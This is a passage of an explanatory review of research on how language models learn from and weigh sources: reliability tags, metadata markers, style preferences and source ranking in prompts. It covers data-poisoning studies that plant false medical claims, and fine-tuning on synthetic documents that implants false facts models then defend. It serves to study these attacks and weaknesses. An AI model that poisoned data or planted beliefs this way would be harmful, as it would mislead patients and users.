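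2. The model reads new definitions, such as "vokdel bgn Darwin" and "mirtas qwe Curie", but no questions about bgn or qwe. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did, and count an answer as correct if it fits Darwin or Curie.

Nothing in the second stage shows whether a definition is right. If the model does better with definitions tagged bgn than with those tagged qwe, the difference must come from what it learned about the tags in the first stage.

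The main experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. The questions covered gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers used vague dates, such as "19th century", because an exact birthday could identify a person without the definition. They divided the people into eight groups.

| Stage | People | Definitions in training | Questions in training |
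|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Reliable tag | Yes, and they agree with the definition |
| 1 | 1,000 | Unreliable tag | Yes, and they contradict the definition |
| 1 | 400 | None | Yes, with the made-up name |
| 1 | 400 | None | Yes, with the real name |
| 2 | 320 | Reliable tag | No |
| 2 | 320 | Unreliable tag | No |
| 2 | 320 | A new tag | No |
| Test only | 240 | None | No |

For the people in the first stage, the researchers included five of the six questions in training and used the sixth as a test. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, names and group assignments.

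After the first stage, the model answered the sixth question better if it had seen a reliable definition than if it had seen none. Unreliable definitions made its answers slightly worse than no definition, so the model had partly internalized them. After the second stage, it answered questions about new names better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically clear. It was larger when the researchers asked for the person's name ("What is the name of xyz?"), although the model got fewer of these questions right overall.

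The model made less use of the unreliable definitions when it answered questions, but not because it had memorized them less well. Its training loss was practically the same for both tags, so it could predict the text of either kind of definition equally well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and researchers usually design special training procedures for it. Here the model was trained only to predict the next token, yet the first stage changed what it learned from documents in the second. This change didn't lower its loss in the second stage, because no questions followed the documents there.

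### When the effect appears

The effect became noticeable in Pythia at about one billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the test requires background knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that an answer about the UK contradicts the definition. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence from T5, which has a different design, is mixed. In two-stage training, the effect appeared with questions about people but apparently not with questions about books and films.

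The order of the words matters too. The standard order is the tag, the made-up name, then the real name. When the made-up name came after the real one, the model did very badly on the naming question and showed no effect. This fits the reversal curse, an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came after both names, there was no effect on the naming question and only a weak one on the other questions. Source information may therefore help less at the end of a document than at the start.

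In the main experiment, the tags always showed whether a definition was correct, but other experiments used less reliable tags. When each tag was right half of the time, the model ignored the tags and internalized definitions according to whether they agreed with the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the other tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tags than on the answers. It internalized wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one.

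If a good reference book said that xyz is Cleopatra, but five answers described a male actor from the 20th century, a careful reader would instead conclude that the entry was one of the book's rare mistakes. The model had seen five such answers for every name in this test. It had learned a useful rule about sources, but it applied the rule even where it had better evidence.

On the naming question, the model did better with definitions that had the reliable tag than with those that had the unreliable one, but it did best with definitions that had a tag it had never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. The naming test in this two-stage experiment therefore doesn't show that a good record earns a source extra trust. When they trained a model on both stages at once, however, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, as one would expect.

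Two smaller experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to language models with a lot of prior knowledge. In one, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up names for numbers. A definition might state that xyz is 42, and the questions asked whether xyz's number was in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. When the model had enough training questions per name to reach 99% accuracy, the definitions made no difference, so they seem to have mattered only when there was too little other evidence. In the other experiment, an image classifier learned names for grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern at the top of the image as the tag, and also showed the effect.

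### Why would a tag change what a model learns?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. One is *gradient alignment*. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss on a document would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If *g* is the gradient for a definition and *h* the gradient for a question about the same name, a step of size η on the definition lowers the loss on the question by roughly

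η (*g* · *h*) = η |*g*| |*h*| cos θ,

where |*g*| and |*h*| are the lengths of the two gradients and θ is the angle between them. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also teaches the model the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without changing its answer.

According to this explanation, the first stage brings the model to a point where reliable definitions and their questions have better-aligned gradients. The researchers suspect that training on small batches causes this. Smith and colleagues had shown that small batches favour parameter values at which different batches have similar gradients. Aligning a reliable definition with its questions harms the training loss less than aligning a misleading one, so the model might mainly align the reliable ones.

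To test this, the researchers took models after the first stage and calculated gradients for names from the second stage, which the models had not yet seen. The cosine (cos θ) was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, and so was the product *g* · *h*. But the squared distance between the gradients was about the same for both tags, or even larger for the reliable one. This can happen when the gradients are longer, because

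|*g* − *h*|² = |*g*|² + |*h*|² − 2 |*g*| |*h*| cos θ.

For instance, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8. Two gradients of length 1.2 with a cosine of 0.2 have a squared distance of 2.3, even though they are better aligned. The gradients for the reliable tag were longer, which probably explains the result. Still, in theory small-batch training reduces the variance of the gradients, which depends on these distances, so the measurement closest to the theory does not support it.

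The agreement on *g* · *h* is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the approximation above, a higher *g* · *h* means training on a definition improves the answers more, which is nearly the effect that needs explaining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge they don't know what causes the alignment.

They also varied the batch size. The effect weakened as batches grew and nearly disappeared when a batch contained almost the whole training set. The theory predicts this, but the model also did worse on all the other questions with large batches, so it may have learned less. With the one-billion-parameter model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size.

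The other explanation is *selective retrieval*. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places among its parameters, and learn in the first stage to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. It would then also retrieve new definitions with the reliable tag, because they would be stored in the same place.

If the model checks the tag when it answers, its activations should contain some trace of the tag. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations for questions about a made-up name, to predict which tag its definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, even at predicting whether the name had a definition in the training data. When the made-up name came before the tag, the probes succeeded. Since the effect appeared with both word orders, it doesn't seem to require information that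 such a probe can find.

The linear probe's failure makes it unlikely that the model retrieves the tag and then uses it to determine whether to rely on the definition. It doesn't rule this out, because a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The researchers suggest a modified explanation, in which the model always searches where reliable definitions are stored and retrieves only noise if the name isn't there. But a probe should probably distinguish noise from a stored definition, and the researchers can't explain why it didn't.

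One could also say that the model has learned what the tags mean, roughly "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description helpful but say it would not have let anyone predict the result. When they ran only the second stage and replaced the tags with "is" and "is not", the model did better with "is" than with "is not" on naming questions, but not on questions about people's lives. The random tags had made a difference on both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the model as inferring how reliable the source is, because that hypothesis accounts for the answers it has seen. The paper attributes a similar finding to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues. This account also describes what the model achieves but doesn't explain how training produces it.

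### A reliable source can be one that repeats popular errors

In these experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the question-answer documents. These documents are part of the training data, so the model doesn't need an external check, but it also can't tell whether they are true. Suppose most of them repeat the myth that cold weather causes colds. A medical journal that denies the myth would then look less reliable than a website that repeats it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness when most of the doctors share an error.

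The effect also requires the source to have a track record, and a source that only looks trustworthy or untrustworthy may make less difference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks stating that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. How credible the documents looked didn't strongly affect how well the model learned the false facts.

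The researchers started every invented document with the same marker and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts, to keep the model from bringing up the invented fact in unrelated conversations. The model still often accepted the false claims when they were plausible. This is consistent with Krasheninnikov's result, because nothing in the training data showed that documents with this marker were wrong. It does show that a marker alone won't stop a model from believing the documents that carry it.

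### What a marker adds during pretraining

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used small artificial data sets and left it to future work to look for the effect in the data developers actually use. Most work on markers in pretraining has instead aimed to make models learn more from the same amount of text.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple formula for what a marker changes. If a model doesn't know whether a text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit, it has to guess from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

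P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text),

where the sum runs over the sources. With a marker, the model knows the source and can leave out the guess.

Suppose 10% of the relevant Wikipedia texts and 70% of the relevant Reddit posts claim that an herb shortens a fever. If a passage has no source marker and is equally likely to come from either site, a model that matches frequencies gives the claim a probability of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%. With a marker naming the site, it gives 10% for Wikipedia and 70% for Reddit. If someone asks about the herb without a marker, in words that fit both sites equally well, the best prediction is 40% again.

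An ideal next-token predictor therefore gains nothing from markers when it answers a question without them. It learns more precisely what each site claims, but not which site to believe. Real models are not ideal, and markers can affect which facts they learn first or store best, as in implicit meta-learning.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a large effect on storage. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people, with facts such as birthdays and employers, and calculated how many bits of this knowledge each model stored. A GPT-2-style model stored about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact. The researchers then diluted the biographies with "junk", so that only an eighth of the training text was useful. The junk was biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so each appeared too rarely for the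 model to learn much about that person.

Adding the junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by up to a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. A model with 100 million parameters would go from storing about 100 million bits to 5 million. When the researchers put a special marker in front of every useful biography, the loss was only a factor of two, which would leave 50 million bits. After 300 exposures to each fact, the model with the marker stored as much as a model trained without junk did after 100.

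Nobody told the model what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that if web pages started with their domain names, a model could discover on its own that wikipedia.org is rich in knowledge and learn more from it, but they didn't test this with real websites. Their junk data was harmful because its facts, though not false, hardly ever came up again. When they replaced it with biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model's useful knowledge didn't suffer. The marker therefore identified text whose facts were worth memorizing because they would recur. A website that keeps repeating the same false claim would also fit that description.

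### Web addresses on real pages

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested domain names as source markers on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document started with the domain name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the model had to predict only the text after it. For the last 10%, they left the names out, because a model trained with them throughout did badly without them.

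A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so using the names reduced the training text needed by a third. The researchers then replaced the names with other strings.

| String in front of each document | Average score on ten tests |
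|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Ending of the domain name, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Topic in two or three words, written by another model | 56.6% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| A random string for each domain name | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |

The random strings worked as well as real names such as "wikipedia", so the markers only had to show which documents belonged together. This fits Krasheninnikov's experiment, which also used meaningless tags. But topics worked almost as well, and documents on the same topic can come from both good and bad sources, so the gain may not come from the model learning about reliability.

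Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain but tested neither. The model may give more weight to groups of useful documents, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. Or the markers may help it organize the documents without the model learning which group is better. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost, although they expect little variation between runs.

Another team, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), partly confirmed the gain in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value, leaving the marker empty for a random 10% of the text throughout training. With full web addresses as markers, the model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. Coarse quality scores and broad topics didn't help, and adding a quality score to the address made the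 model slightly worse than the ordinary one.

The benefit depended on how the researchers tested the model. When the prompt contained five solved examples, the average score was 47.8% after training with addresses and 46.7% after training without them. When the prompt contained no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues relate this to experiments by Higuchi and colleagues on artificial data, where markers helped only if the prompt was long enough for the model to infer what kind of text it was, and could do harm if the prompt was short. In terms of the formula, a model that has learned separate predictions for each source has to infer the source when the marker is missing, and a short question contains little evidence about it.

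Fan's team also tried Gao's procedure, which includes names for the first 90% of training and then drops them, and found no gain over ordinary training. They say differences in data, models and testing software might explain why their result differs from Gao's. Both teams found that addresses help, but they disagree on how to use them.

### Finer scores, and markers that mean nothing

The quality scores in that experiment may have failed because they were too coarse. They were rounded to whole numbers, and only 3, 4 and 5 were left after filtering. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with finer scores, from about 25 to 50, and with free-form descriptions of each document's topic and format. The model trained with the finer scores matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens, as did the one trained with web addresses. The model trained with the topic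 descriptions took 80 billion.

| Marker in front of each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |

The researchers conclude that markers have to be fine-grained, but the number of categories can't be the whole explanation. The fine quality scores helped even though they had only about 26 values, while the 576 combinations of broad topic and format didn't help.

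The five tokens in the fifth row produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with one point for web addresses, even though they were identical in front of every document and so carried no information about its source or quality. The model apparently used the tokens to infer the quality of the text, since its attention to them varied with the quality of the document.

Web addresses also contain hints about the text. The last part of en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata names the subject, and a model can copy words from it. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the domain name alone gave 47.2% and the part after it 46.9%, so neither accounted for the whole gain. The opening "https://" received much of the model's attention but brought no benefit on its own. Providing both the address and the fine quality score sped up learning at first, but the advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

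Probes gave some evidence that markers affect what a model encodes about a text. Models trained with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores encoded a document's quality more clearly than the ordinary model did, even when the document had no marker. Training with addresses also made it easier for probes to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. Information about authors and quality is some of what a model would need to judge sources. But "quality" here is a classifier's estimate of educational value, based on another language model's ratings, so a clear, well-organized lesson could get a high score even if it taught something false.

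### Do markers make a model believe fewer false claims?

None of these pretraining results answers this question. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model stored, and the later studies measured learning speed and scores on general tests. A model can score higher on such tests because it has stored more facts or interprets the questions more accurately, while still repeating the same popular errors.

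The closest to a direct test is TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used. The model trained with domain names scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary model. The test has about 800 questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly three points, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The ordinary model also reached 37.8% when it trained on more text, as did a model trained on specially selected text. The difference may therefore be due to chance or part of a general improvement.

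A better test would combine the two lines of research. Researchers could pretrain a model on marked pages from websites that contradict each other, with one site agreeing with the rest of the corpus more often than another. They would then ask the model, without showing a marker, about claims that appear on only one of the sites. Krasheninnikov's second stage does this with made-up names, but the pretraining studies don't.

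Developers already use markers for other reasons. Each training example for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large released model, was preceded by a string listing its content type, language, domain and source. The model's technical report gives faster and more efficient learning as the reason.

Markers can also help a model keep contradictory answers apart without choosing between them. *MAPLE* (2026) studies this for news from different places, where the same question can have several valid answers. Keeping source information during pretraining helped modestly but consistently. Most of the useful information probably came from web addresses, partly because they contain country codes and the names of news outlets. This is useful when the right answer depends on where the reader lives. For a claim like the one about the herb, the same ability would let a model accurately repeat each website's answer,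 including the wrong ones.

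## Conflicting biographies in newspaper and novel style

Most training documents aren't labeled with their source, but their style can hint at it. A sober text with correct spelling could well come from a newspaper, while one that opens with "Once upon a time" probably doesn't. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use such hints when two training texts contradict each other. Their models slightly favored the version in the more formal style.

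### Two versions of the same life

The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They also gave each person a second set of details that differed on all five. For each person, five texts in one style contained the first set and five in another style contained the second. In the newspaper-style texts, for example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012 and studied wildlife biology at Stanford, while in the novel-style texts she was born in Paris in 1803.

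Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on these texts. They tested it with short, plain sentences such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is", followed by one date or the other. The *preference score* of style A over style B is the percentage of test sentences for which

P(version from the A texts) > P(version from the B texts).

A score of 50 is neutral. A score of 64 means the A version has the higher probability in 64 of 100 cases, but it doesn't measure how much higher. The flaw in Krestnikov's pairwise test doesn't affect this test, because each style has a single version of every detail and the same number of texts.

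| Comparison (the score is for the first style) | All five details | Birth date | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 59.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 56.5 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
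| Social media over novel | 50.2 | 52.9 | 49.5 |

The two formal styles tie, as do the two informal ones, and each formal style beats both informal ones. The poorly spelled texts use spellings such as "atended" and "hiyer edukashun".

Much of the effect comes from birth dates. The researchers also tried test sentences in novel style, to see whether the plain wording had favoured the newspapers. The average score for newspaper over novel barely changed (64.8), but the scores for single details changed a lot with the wording, falling from 80.1 to 57.0 for birth dates and rising from 63.7 to 83.5 for majors.

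Other models showed similar preferences. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3 for preferring newspaper style to social media style, but only 53.3 for preferring correct spelling to poor spelling. Two Chinese models, tested on translated texts, scored 57.2 and 60.1 for newspaper style, and both scored 58.8 for correct spelling. Larger Pythia models preferred newspaper style more strongly. When texts in ten styles all contradicted each other, the versions in the style of textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles were preferred most often.

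### Do models learn which styles agree with the rest?

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour features that were associated with agreement between texts in earlier training data. If claims in newspaper articles usually match other texts and claims in novels usually don't, a model could learn to give more weight to claims in newspaper style.

They tested this with cues that had no history. One was a phrase at the start of a biography, "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. The other cue used a single invented newspaper, Global News, with volume numbers below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B, so that the model had to compare numbers to tell the groups apart. The people fell into two sets:

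1. Each person in the evidence set had one biography from A and a contradictory one from B. Further texts without any cue supported one version or the other, in a ratio that the researchers varied.
2. Each person in the test set had only the two contradictory biographies. Nothing else in the data showed which was right.

When the extra texts supported A and B equally (5:5), the preference score on the test set was close to 50. As A's majority grew, the score rose for all five details, both with the names and with the volume numbers. At a ratio of 9:1, the score for the newspaper names rose during training and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data. The result resembles what Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with random tags.

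The researchers then applied the same method to the model's existing preference for newspaper style over novel style. Without any extra texts, the model clearly favoured the newspaper version. When the extra texts supported both styles equally, the score dropped to about 50, and when they supported the novels 9:1, the model favoured the novel version.

A simpler explanation for the original preference is that formal prose is easier to learn from. Newspaper sentences tend to put the name, date and place close together, while novels surround them with other words. In a separate experiment without contradictions, the model learned faster from newspaper and scientific style and answered more questions correctly at the end. Li and colleagues count this as another sign of preference, but it fits the simpler explanation just as well. The reversal is harder to explain this way, because adding texts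 about other people removed the newspapers' advantage, and such texts don't make a novel any easier to learn from.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create or reverse a preference through agreement. The original preference may have arisen the same way in pretraining, but that is still a guess because the researchers couldn't afford to pretrain models on controlled data. All their biographies were also synthetic.

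### When the contradiction is in the prompt

The contradictory texts discussed so far were training data. A model that searches the web also finds contradictions in the documents it reads just before answering, and it could use style or source differently there.

An early study found that a text's style hardly affected which answer a model gave. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagree on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and told it to rely only on these texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

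The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Making the paragraphs more relevant to the question raised it. Even adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question, which anyone who runs a website can do, raised the win rate considerably.

This seems to contradict the results on biographies, but the two studies differ. Wan and colleagues measured reading rather than learning, and compared ordinary web pages with edited versions of the same pages, which is a smaller contrast than between a newspaper and a novel. They also left out the web addresses, so their models couldn't take the source into account.

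Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, instead removed style and varied only the source. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

Their score is the change in an answer's probability when the sources appear. If a model gives an answer a 55% probability without sources, and 70% once a government agency supports it and a social media user contradicts it, the agency scores 15 points. The study covered 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders.

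All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private persons and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The age and gender of private persons had only weak effects. The ranking largely held when the models could choose "Can't be answered", although most of them rarely chose it, even when they had no information about the sources.

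### Two copies outweigh a better source

The ranking of sources broke down when a weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users' claims in three arrangements, and measured how much each changed the score compared with setting one source against one other.

| Users who support the claim | Times their table appears | Average change in the score |
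|---|---|---|
| Two | Twice | 33.9 points |
| Two | Once, with both names above it | 6.2 points |
| One | Twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third arrangements, every model switched to the social media version. In the second, the models kept the government version. Whether a model switches depends almost entirely on how often the text appears and hardly at all on how many people support it.

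A careful reader would do nearly the opposite. By Goldman's argument, a second independent user adds some evidence, while a second copy of the same post adds none. Apparently, a false table only has to appear twice in the search results to override a government agency.

The researchers told the models to assess the sources and not to let repetition influence their choice. These instructions weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

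Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in contests between government agencies and social media users. The training had included only newspapers and private persons, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source. They don't know whether it would also extend to realistic documents, since all their data were short tables with two equally plausible values.

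### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) varied style and source together. They had GPT-4o write texts about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. They gave each text a matching web address and placed it among irrelevant pages. The model being tested had instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources.

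The test has three tasks. In the first, only a dubious source has the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a dubious one contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out anything that only the dubious source claims. The table shows error rates with 4chan as the dubious source and Britannica as the good one.

| Model | Repeated 4chan's answer when it was the only one | Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two conflicted | Used 4chan's claim in a summary |
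|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to help most when two sources conflict. But o3, which almost always chose Britannica over 4chan, almost always repeated 4chan when it had no other source. It could rank the two sources but not reject a poor one. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

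Ahdritz and Kleiman emphasize that the models can correctly identify which sources are reliable. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. The other two studies found similar gaps between models' stated judgments and their behaviour. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer contradicted the preference the models had shown with the tables. Under the operational definition of belief, these models therefore have no single belief about a source.

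A further test used real news. The researchers paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable websites, and inserted a harmless contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates were higher than on the synthetic texts:

- 43.1% against an average of 32.3% for Llama 3.3 70B
- 28.8% against 20.3% for GPT-4o
- 24.0% against 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

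Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the models had fewer clues about which article was reliable because both were written like news. If so, part of the models' success on the synthetic texts came from style, and that advantage shrank once the unreliable source also sounded like a newspaper. The evidence is weaker for Gemini because nearly all of its errors were "I don't know" answers, which it gave in 22% of the cases.

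### Documents against users

The source can also be the person asking. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, the models read a claim about the answer from a user, a document or both, and the claim could be right or wrong.

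The researchers compared users with documents by estimating how much a correct assertion from each multiplies the odds that the model answers correctly. For GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions, the odds were multiplied by 12.1 for a user and 18.4 for a document, a ratio of 0.66. The ratio was below 1, meaning that documents had more influence, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. For the Llama models, it averaged 1.19 after pretraining and 0.85 after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the preference for documents seems to come partly from that later training.

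These factors came from a mix of formulaic assertions and assertions that fitted the context of the question. The average ratio was about 0.85 with formulaic assertions alone. With assertions that fitted the context, it rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on arithmetic, so the models hardly distinguished between users and documents any more. This agrees with the finding that relevance determines which web page a model believes, and it limits what we can infer about ordinary text from the ranking of government agencies and newspapers.

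Most of the models were also easily swayed. When their own answer was wrong and a source gave the right one, they adopted it in 78% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the questions and the source. They kept their own answer in only 31% to 41% of cases when it was right and the source was wrong. Models can be swayed even when they seem confident. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading material.

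Li, Li and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning models on examples with correct, false and conflicting assertions. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters then kept its correct answers 67% of the time, up from 18%. But it also accepted corrections less often, in 65% of cases, down from 92%. The training also needed an external check, because it used the correct answers.

### How far can a reader rely on style?

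Suppose the reader of the ten medical books finds that 80% of claims in formal texts are true, and 60% of claims in plain ones. A formal text and a plain text now contradict each other on a yes/no question. If their errors are independent, the odds that the formal one is right are

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 2.67,

a probability of 73%. Style is a useful signal here, but if she always sides with the formal text, she will reject a true claim in 27% of such conflicts.

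All of those true claims come from people who write plainly. A nurse who misspells words or writes in her second language may know more about her patients than the hospital's press office does. The biography experiment tested spelling mistakes but not dialects or non-native English, so it doesn't show how large the penalty for those would be. Schuster and colleagues make the related point that institutions can be less credible than the marginalized people they drown out. They also recall a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on atomic submarines more than they trusted Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, whereas a fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored Pravda.

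The signal also works only if unreliable authors don't write formally. If half of the formal texts came from authors who are right only 40% of the time but have learned to write formally, the reliability of formal texts would fall to 60%, the same as for plain ones, and readers couldn't use style to judge which texts are reliable. Language models have made such imitation easy. GPT-4 wrote the newspaper-style biographies of people who never existed, and GPT-4o wrote the Britannica articles about invented agencies.

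A model might adjust to such a change by itself. If formal texts in its training data began to contradict everything else, its preference for them should fade, as it did when the researchers gave the novels more support. But this requires the false texts to contradict the rest. If many well-written texts repeat the same false claim, the model may come to favour their style even more.

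## False medical claims and invented facts in well-written text

A reader can't use style to identify false texts that are as well written as true ones, or agreement between texts if the false ones all make the same claim. Krestnikov's models mostly failed to prefer the truth over such coherent errors, but they were trained only on mathematics. A model already trained on a wide range of text may also be able to detect a new false claim because it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere.

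### Medical misinformation in training data

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on language models by placing false medical claims in a popular training data set. Even a small amount of misinformation led to models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by a US health agency. Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone neurosurgeon whose team did the work, says that language models rely heavily on unverified training data.

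A small amount of false text can matter because a model's answer to a question depends on the documents about that question, which are usually a small part of the corpus. Suppose that, in a corpus of a billion documents, 200 correctly describe whether a certain drug is safe for people with asthma. If another 300 get it wrong, they make up only 0.00003% of the corpus but 60% of the documents on this question. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in those documents would be wrong 60% of the time.

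By the same arithmetic, a standard test could miss the damage. An exam with 1,000 medical questions might include one question about this drug or none, so the model's score would hardly change. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a report for health managers on the study, recommends validation beyond conventional benchmarks, including comparing a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease.

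This is an external check, like Google's use of Freebase to score web pages, and probably has the same limits. If the graph has no entry linking a herb to a fever, that could mean the herb doesn't work or that nobody has studied it.

### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model comes to believe invented facts, such as their claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as established and agreed on the supporting details. The researchers compared fine-tuning on these documents with two other methods. One was a system prompt (instructions that a model reads before the conversation) written to convince the model of the fact. The other was directly editing the parameters that link one concept to another.

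The first test was whether the model used the false fact in related reasoning. Without mentioning the baking temperature, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The fine-tuned and prompted models usually applied the false fact, while the edited ones did not. In one case, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

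The variety of the documents mattered. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the fact elsewhere.

The second test measured resistance to challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, but the fine-tuned ones mostly kept defending it and sometimes argued that the second model should accept it.

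Giving a fine-tuned Qwen3 model up to about 1,200 tokens to reason, with instructions to look for contradictions, did not consistently reduce its belief in false claims. Its position changed during the reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One response included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

For the third test, the researchers used 200 general-knowledge questions to train a probe on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. For most of the invented facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But it did the same for the prompted models, which abandoned the facts under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a firm belief.

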